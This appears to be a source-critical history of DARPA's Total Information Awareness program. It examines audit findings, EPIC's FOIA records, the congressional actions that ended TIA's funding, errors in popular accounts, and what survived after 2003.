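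The Inspector General found that senior officials expected the police to use TIA as well. Aldridge had told reporters that if TIA proved useful, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would receive it "to help them in their battle against domestic terrorism". DARPA had talked with the FBI about joining the experiments, though it had no formal agreement with any agency outside the Defense Department. The audit's "TIA Vision Overview" chart has one track for law enforcement and another for foreign intelligence, and describes counterterrorism as a war on two fronts, "at home and abroad".

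DARPA's director objected to this part of the audit. According to the auditors, he wanted them to state explicitly that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement. He acknowledged that the police could use the technology but said that Congress and other authorities would first have to approve it. The distinction between building a tool and deciding who may use it is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the auditors' main point that developers who expect the police to use a system should design it with that in mind.

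The ACLU, a civil liberties group, told Congress that the limit to foreigners came from a temporary restriction Congress had imposed on the program. It also said that TIA officials had told the group they wanted to overturn the restriction, but the only evidence for this is the ACLU's own account. The department wrote at length about what would happen if agencies ever applied TIA to data on Americans, but mostly to list the safeguards they would need.

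### What DARPA paid for

DARPA's contractors were building an artificial population to test the value of transaction data. About 10 million imaginary people called each other, traveled and bought things, which produced billions of records. Researchers added behavior that looked suspicious but was innocent. Teams playing terrorists then planned attacks and inserted the transactions the attacks would require. Universities and companies tried to find those transactions among the rest.

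The department had no results to report in May 2003. It wrote that "there is no reason to proceed" if the methods could not find terrorists even in simulated data. If they could, the next step would be to weigh the legal and policy implications. Synthetic data protected real people during the research, but the research was meant to find out whether their records would be worth searching.

DARPA also paid outside organizations to examine that possibility. It hired the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies to review which databases and electronic transaction data were available and whether the government could properly use them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies was to look for forms of oversight and legal protection that would allow some searches for patterns. The auditors correctly listed both contracts as privacy safeguards, but the contracts also show that DARPA's interest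 in outside data had gone beyond a few emails.

The auditors reviewed three contracts for TIA's architecture and found that none required work on privacy. But a fourth architecture agreement included one privacy task for a subcontractor, and Genisys Privacy Protection was a separate program. DARPA planned to spend $13.8 million on that program from fiscal 2003 to 2005, compared with $22.8 million on Genisys itself.

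The auditors also wrote that the Pentagon took specific action on privacy only after Congress and the public raised questions. That is true of its oversight boards, the first of which met in February 2003, but not of its research. DARPA had asked for privacy technology in its March 2002 call for proposals, eight months before TIA became national news.

The auditors mainly criticized DARPA for not carrying out a privacy impact assessment, a written account of how a new system will protect personal information. DARPA's director replied that the law did not require one. The auditors agreed, since the requirement did not cover intelligence systems, but said an assessment was prudent for technology that the police might use. The Pentagon's research director accepted their recommendation and said that formal assessments should come before any operational use.

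### What DARPA tested on real data

By May 2003, nine military and intelligence organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, had agreed to join TIA's experimental network. Its main node was at INSCOM. Analysts used the network to find connections in data from detainees from Afghanistan and to assess intelligence on Iraq, including its weapons. They also filtered large amounts of foreign intelligence. The department called the early results very impressive but kept the details classified. Of the tools that had raised the most privacy concerns, the network used only those from the link-finding program EELD, and only on foreign intelligence.

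Foreign intelligence files can still contain information about Americans. An INSCOM paper of January 15, 2003, attached to the department's report, states that the command could lawfully keep such information if it related to the command's mission, which included international terrorism. It adds that in a system collecting hundreds of millions of events a day, "inadvertent collection of U.S. person information does occur", despite filters. The legal term "U.S. person" covers citizens and permanent residents. An analyst would not know the information was there until a search brought it up, and lawyers would have to review it before it went into an intelligence report.

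Five directives from Poindexter, dated April 7, 2003, set rules for the experiments. They barred TIA staff and contractors from collecting data but allowed them to load test software with data that an intelligence agency had already collected, following that agency's rules on Americans. The department told Congress that Poindexter had issued the directives, but the copies it attached are marked "draft". The directives came more than ten months after the Mistral experiment.

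The wording of the department's assurance about data varied. The summary limited real data to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence that the government had legally obtained, but the privacy chapter referred to any information "legally obtainable and usable by the Federal Government", which could include records bought from a company like Acxiom. Some of the related research did not fit even the narrower version. Contractors had used public information about the September 11 hijackers to test whether software could detect a terrorist cell becoming active. A face recognition program planned for fiscal 2004 was to run experiments on databases of at least one million individuals, and the department did not say where their pictures would come from.

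No released record shows that TIA searched Americans' bank, medical or travel records. Computerwoche reported that, in a separate affair, Acxiom had supplied data on millions of airline passengers to an Alabama company working on an antiterrorism study for the Defense Department, but the magazine did not connect that study to TIA.

The audit adds little independent evidence on this point. The auditors visited DARPA's headquarters and interviewed Pentagon officials, but they did not list INSCOM among the places they visited, and they cited DARPA's assurance about where the intelligence data came from. The Pentagon's research director asked them to conclude that TIA had not violated US privacy policies. Instead, they answered that their report "does not assert or conclude" that any violations had occurred.

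## How historians and reporters use the record

EPIC still keeps its TIA pages online as an archive, and the table of contractors is the best place to start reading the papers. The table links project titles to statements of work and dollar amounts to award forms, and it also links to Poindexter's letters as four PDF files. EPIC last updated its main TIA page on March 21, 2005, before it announced Acxiom's proposal to the Justice Department.

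The files of letters are smaller than when EPIC first posted them. beSpacific's *TIA Database Mining Contracts Awarded*, a notice on a legal research blog, listed them at 5.6, 6.4, 5.0 and 3.5 megabytes and warned that the copies varied in quality. EPIC's table lists them at 728, 872, 688 and 476 kilobytes. Each file is between seven and eight times smaller, and the similar ratios suggest that EPIC compressed the scans rather than removed pages. Anyone who finds a name illegible might be able to read it in an early copy.

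Other groups hold different papers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected the legislative records. Its *Total Information Awareness* lists the Pentagon's report to Congress, the bills and amendments, the September 2003 conference report and several senators' letters, but none of EPIC's contract papers. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, has a "TIA Systems Plan".

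DARPA's public page on the program, *Total Information Awareness (TIA) System* (2002), survives as a print of an Internet Archive capture from August 17, 2002. It describes TIA as a "FY02 new-start program", which fits the Mistral experiment of May 2002 better than it fits the later starting date the Pentagon gave Congress.

### Tracing a paper to its origin

EPIC's pages combine records from its lawsuits, material DARPA had already published and EPIC's own commentary. The table's sources are the easiest to identify because EPIC explains where each column came from. The contractor, control number, project title and government contact come from the letters, and the dates and amounts come from the award forms.

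The February 2003 analysis takes more care. Its long quotations come from BAA-02-08, which was public in March 2002, and its company names and project titles come from the letters. The remark about "domestic surveillance infrastructure" is EPIC's own. On its main TIA page, EPIC doesn't separate its own claims from what the documents say. It wrote that officials envisioned TIA giving law enforcement access to private data "without suspicion of wrongdoing or a warrant", but cited no document for this.

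Dates sometimes show whether EPIC got its material from the Pentagon's releases. The Pentagon released its first TIA record to EPIC in December 2002, so anything EPIC showed before then came from somewhere else. That includes the graphics from the November 25 press briefing, which EPIC took from DARPA's website.

One of EPIC's descriptions could mislead a careful reader. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Act Gallery* (2003), posted on March 14, presents Poindexter's letters and adds that the documents reveal "actual dollar amounts" the government planned to allocate. Two weeks earlier, EPIC had written that the letters did not show how much funding any proposal received. EPIC may have received the first award forms in between. Either way, an author who cites the letters for a dollar figure is citing the wrong document.

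The InternetNews article *Pentagon Spy Program Approves Proposals*, published on March 3, 2003, also repeated EPIC's claim about "unprecedented fees" almost word for word and presented it as fact. A historian who cites both EPIC and InternetNews on the fees is therefore relying on a single source, EPIC, which is a party to the lawsuit.

### What reporters and scholars cite

Reporters made the most direct use of the contract papers. A news story carried by Fox News took its project descriptions and amounts from them, but it stated that DARPA "financed 26 research projects" when the letters prove only 26 approvals. Some coverage of the Acxiom email was also imprecise. Defense Tech reported in February 2004 that DARPA was considering the company as a supplier. Computerwoche later wrote that Acxiom "was considered a primary information provider", which could be misread to mean that DARPA had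 chosen Acxiom.

John Markoff's *New York Times* report of November 9, 2002, which a reader copied to the mailing list Politech (2002), made TIA famous. It drew on Pentagon documents and Poindexter's speeches and owed nothing to EPIC's lawsuits. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used the same kind of material in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The book's appendix on TIA cites the system description of July 2002 and Poindexter's speech of that August. It lists DARPA as the author of the system description, although employees of Hicks & Associates and Booz Allen Hamilton wrote it.

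These choices make sense because the contract records name companies and amounts, while someone writing about the legality or purpose of TIA needs to know how the system would have worked. In a 2008 law review article, Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz discuss TIA "and Progeny" as part of a debate over searching for suspicious patterns in data about people nobody yet suspects. Two of the objections they report don't depend on which companies won the contracts. One is that the Fourth Amendment requires suspicion of an individual before a search. The other is that false matches could put innocent people on watch lists or in detention.

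The largest scholarly use of EPIC's FOIA work, *Big Brother's Little Helpers* (Hoofnagle 2004), is about ChoicePoint and other data brokers, not Total Information Awareness. It summarizes three years of research based on more than 1,500 documents that nine federal agencies released under FOIA. Hoofnagle was EPIC's deputy counsel during part of that time. He dated the article August 1, 2003, six months before EPIC announced the Acxiom email.

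Hoofnagle's documents record actual purchases of personal information, which the TIA papers do not. He found that police could quickly obtain a wide range of personal information from the brokers, that agencies had signed many of the contracts without competitive bidding, and that there was almost no sign of controls against misuse by employees. He concluded that the Privacy Act, which limits how the government collects personal information, should cover the brokers too. His findings make it more plausible that DARPA could have bought such data, since other agencies were already doing so, but they are not evidence that it did.

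Robert O'Harrow, who wrote *No Place to Hide*, interviewed the people involved. In the American RadioWorks interview *John Poindexter*, Poindexter described TIA's long-term objective as giving decision makers "the best and most detailed information" they could get. The interview is better evidence of what Poindexter wanted than a form letter with his signature. But he was looking back and defending his program, so the documents from 2002 should take precedence where they conflict with his account.

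### Did the releases bring TIA down?

The order of events makes this unlikely for the first limits Congress imposed. Most of the dates below are from EPIC's notices, which could appear a day or more after the events.

| Date | Congress and the Pentagon | Records released to EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2002 | | Study of privacy technology |
| January 24, 2003 | Senate adopts limits on TIA | |
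| February 12, 2003 | House and Senate negotiators keep the limits | |
| February 27, 2003 | | Letters to companies |
| April 4, 2003 | | Statements of work |
| May 20, 2003 | Pentagon reports to Congress | |
| July 29, 2003 | DARPA cancels FutureMAP | |
| September 26, 2003 | Congress ends TIA's funding and closes the IAO | |
| February 5, 2004 | | Email about Acxiom |

The January limits came from an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Under the Senate's version, money for developing TIA would stop 60 days after the bill passed unless Congress received a detailed report on the program. The negotiators extended the deadline to 90 days. No agency could deploy TIA without authorization from Congress, but the president could approve continued funding, and the military could use the system in operations outside the United States.

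At the time of the Senate vote, EPIC's TIA suits had produced only one study, which did not review TIA. The pressure came from other sources. On January 14, a coalition that included EPIC wrote to Congress asking it to stop the program. Three members of the Senate Judiciary Committee had just sent the attorney general seven pages of questions about data mining. In a May 2003 report, the ACLU attributed the Wyden limits to public outcry over media stories. Those stories relied largely on material DARPA itself had published.

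The letters' effect on the September vote is harder to judge. By then the contractor letters had been public for seven months and had led to news stories, so they may have helped to keep TIA unpopular. But two other events in those months probably mattered more. The Pentagon's report gave Congress its first long official account of the program, and then FutureMAP caused an uproar. This IAO project was to test whether futures markets, in which people trade on what they expect to happen, could predict terrorist attacks. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) announced the project's withdrawal on July 29, after news stories about its trading website, the Policy Analysis Market. Poindexter resigned soon afterward.

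The only evidence that the TIA letters had an effect is their timing, but the effect of another EPIC release that spring can be traced. In April 2003, EPIC reported that its papers on ChoicePoint's sale of Latin Americans' personal data had led Mexican officials and the president of Nicaragua to announce investigations. EPIC also obtained a message in which the US embassy in Mexico warned Washington that "a potential firestorm may be brewing".

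The Wyden amendment was a better source of information than the lawsuits. According to the ACLU, it required the Pentagon to explain TIA in detail, assess its likely effectiveness and its effect on privacy, and list the laws that governed its data. Most of what the public knows about TIA's experiments and safeguards comes from the resulting report. The report's release was not assured, and EFF's archive includes letters asking the heads of the CIA, the Defense Department and the Justice Department to make it public.

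### Errors in popular accounts

The Wyden amendment has led to a common mistake about when TIA ended. In These Times' *Name Game*, written after the May report, states that Congress "halted funding" in January. The Senate had only set a condition, which the Pentagon then met, and the money continued until September. The same article dates Poindexter's conviction to 1991, the year an appeals court reversed it. American RadioWorks introduces him as a former director of DARPA, though he ran only one of its offices.

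Accounts of TIA's origin also differ, mainly because they treat different events as its start. The publisher's synopsis of Shane Harris's *The Watchers*, as given by Blackwell's, begins in 1983, when the Beirut bombing that killed 241 US servicemen led Poindexter to think about how to analyze intelligence faster. In O'Harrow's documentary, American RadioWorks credits Brian Sharkey, a former DARPA official, with launching the concept in 1999, which fits the DARPA notice of that May. The funded program dates from 2002. The ACLU's *Total Information Awareness* (2008) says the Pentagon proposed it in 2003, which is too late whichever event is treated as the start.

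A more serious error is the claim, in later versions of Wikipedia's *Information Awareness Office*, that the office created enormous databases of personal information on everyone in the United States. The papers do not support this, since they describe plans for linking existing databases and record no bulk purchase of Americans' personal data. An early version of the entry, preserved in a 2006 copy, accurately says that TIA was developing technology to "virtually aggregate data" and search it for terrorists.

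It would also be wrong to say that TIA involved no real people's data. According to InformationWeek's *Data Debate*, Douglas Dyer told a privacy conference that the first set of test data was synthetic, but DARPA had indicated that it might also use public information from the media and real intelligence from agencies such as the FBI. Still, testing software on intelligence files is very different from building a database of the whole population.

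Careful writers can come close to the same error through their choice of verb. In an Associated Press review of Byron Tau's *Means of Control*, Bajak wrote that Poindexter meant to prevent attacks "by amassing extensive databases on people and their movements". This is defensible as a statement of intent, because DARPA was interested in travel and other transaction records, but "amassing" suggests a single government collection.

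### What continued after 2003

Later writers most often ask what survived of TIA after its funding ended. EPIC's TIA papers can't show this, because the latest contract in the table dates from February 2003 and the Acxiom papers concern 2002. Evidence for the later period comes from the law itself, officials who spoke to reporters, and later calls for proposals.

Section 8131 of the defense spending act, which SourceWatch's *Total Information Awareness* reproduces, barred money for TIA but exempted tools, described in a classified annex, for analyzing foreign intelligence on terrorism. EPIC immediately saw another gap, writing in its notice of September 26, 2003, that a project called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data would apparently go ahead at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office of the intelligence agencies.

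The Associated Press confirmed part of this in February 2004, in a passage that the user unassimilatible quoted on the discussion site Slashdot, in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*. Citing congressional, federal and research officials, the agency reported that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. It also reported that Congress had left alone a "separate but similar" $64 million program at ARDA, which had used some of the same researchers. The ARDA program existed alongside TIA, so it was not a continuation of TIA under another name.

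Sharkey told American RadioWorks that the agencies had liked TIA but "didn't want to touch it" while it was in the news, and that there was now "a keen interest in what was done here". He was well placed to know because he was briefing them, but he also worked for a large defense contractor, which gave him a reason to describe demand as strong.

*TIA 2.0* (2006) draws on a paper written for potential contractors, the same type of source as BAA-02-08, to show that Tangram built on TIA programs. Tangram was an intelligence research program to improve the detection of terrorists. According to the contractor paper, existing systems relied on "guilt-by-association models", which linked suspects to possible associates but gave analysts little information about why the links mattered. Tangram was to improve on these and to study "collective inferencing", which tries to calculate suspicion scores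 for everyone in a network at the same time.

Together, these sources make a strong case that agencies kept some of TIA's tools and ideas. Some accounts claim more. Privacy SOS writes that TIA's data mining programs went to the National Security Agency, and the synopsis on Blackwell's site calls TIA "a secretly funded operation" that still gathers personal information. The officials and the Tangram paper describe separate projects in several places rather than a single surviving system. They also do not establish whose records the surviving tools searched.

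### Later requests for the records

Further FOIA requests could fill some of these gaps, but the results so far are poor. Two reporters who had asked for information in the summer of 2002 received a reply dated May 23, 2006. It asked whether they were still interested and said the case would be closed unless they returned a signed form within ten working days. They published the letter in CounterPunch (2006) and complained that the press may wait four years for information it has a legal right to. EPIC had sued about three months after its first request.

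Requests for DARPA's records now go through the Office of the Secretary of Defense. DARPA will reroute any request sent to it directly, which may delay the response, according to its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page.

The most recent request with a public file is about the Policy Analysis Market. Alan (2024) filed *Policy Analysis Market 2001* through MuckRock, a website that helps people file requests and posts the correspondence. He asked for DARPA's records and communications on the project from May to December 20, 2001, including its first call for proposals. The Pentagon's FOIA office received the request on June 3, 2024, numbered it 24-F-1350 and sent an interim response. MuckRock listed a due date of July 1, 2024, and its page still showed the request as awaiting a response in September 2025.

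All the records Alan requested predate the IAO, Poindexter's office, which DARPA set up in January 2002. They would show how one of the office's most notorious projects began. For now, the account of its origins comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who worked on the project. Hanson recalls that DARPA issued the call for proposals in May 2001 under the name "Electronic Market-Based Decision Support", with a deadline in August. By December two small companies, Neoteric Technologies and Net Exchange, had won grants. Net Exchange, whose project became the Policy Analysis Market, hired Hanson and a colleague at George Mason University as subcontractors.
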